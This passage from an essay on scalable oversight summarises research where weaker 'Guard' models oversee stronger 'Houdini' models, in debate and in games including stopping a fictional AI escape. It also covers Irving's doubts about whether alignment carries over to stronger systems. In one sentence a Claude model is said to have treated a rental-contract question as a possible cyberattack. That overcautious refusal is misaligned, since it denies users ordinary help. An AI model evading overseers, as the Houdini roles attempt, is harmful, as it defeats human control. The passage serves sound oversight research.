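A safety case for a future system also has to cover what happens as the capability gap between debaters and judge grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, is the main attempt to predict this from games between existing models. In each of four games, a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. One game is debate, where the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The other three are finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, spotting malicious code and stopping a fictional AI from escaping.

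Engels and colleagues gave every model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until models can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game with a known best strategy.

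In debates on TruthfulQA, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, but the debaters' ratings did not. One reason may be that the debating models argue both sides, so greater skill also helps the honest debater. On BoolQ, neither rating changed much with ability.

The researchers then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. For each game, the researchers looked for the number of steps that gave the best overall chance of overseeing a model 400 points above the trusted one in general ability. With a gap that size, the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons.

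The best chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. This doesn't make debate the safest method, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. If the fitted lines are right, a judge facing a 400-point gap would do hardly better than a coin toss.

The estimate assumes that the lines continue and that no model's skill levels off, even though the researchers' own theory includes levelling off. If judges' skill levels off first, oversight of stronger systems would be worse than predicted. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one model fails to detect in its successor could affect every later step. All the models were following prompts, although the researchers would have preferred to train them to deceive. They couldn't do so because many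 of the models were proprietary.

Training might change the lines in either direction. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge and gave the proposer a rebuttal, the judge's reliability started lower but fell about as fast during training as the normal judge's did without a rebuttal. So a wider gap didn't make the decline steeper in that case. But this result covers only one judge and one kind of problem, which is too little to fit a trend to.

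### Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

In August 2026 Irving discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. In *Transcript*, which the forum user gustaf (2026) published, Yudkowsky begins by suggesting that aligning superhuman systems is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Asked to show with a raised hand how strongly he disagreed, if at all, Irving signalled strong disagreement.

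Irving disagrees even though he sees limits in current experiments. In a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that all the evidence AI companies have comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and that behaviour could change suddenly beyond human level. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, which was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after researchers trained it to write poetry.

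The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought this might be true but didn't want to rely on it, and mentioned that a recent Claude model had treated a question about a rental contract as a possible cyberattack. That example shows that generalisation still fails, but not whether such failures become rarer or less serious as models improve. Irving said he and Dario Amodei, his co-author on the original debate proposal, had already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

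Irving also said that current models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy declines, while people can argue for hours. This fits the results of the inference-only debates about code and logic, where later speeches added almost nothing. A rebuttal did help, however, in training with a weak judge. If a superhuman debate would run to hundreds of exchanges, a three-round debate leaves most of it untested.

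Irving proposes combining experiments on the strongest available models with mathematical theory and small experiments designed around a problem expected at superhuman level. His main example is obfuscated arguments, which human debaters found before theorists explained them. Such an argument needs only a set of statements that neither debater can settle, and any debater with limited ability will face some of those. A failure with such a general cause is likely to persist in stronger systems, whereas an honest debater may beat a weak opponent only because the opponent hasn't yet discovered how to use these arguments.
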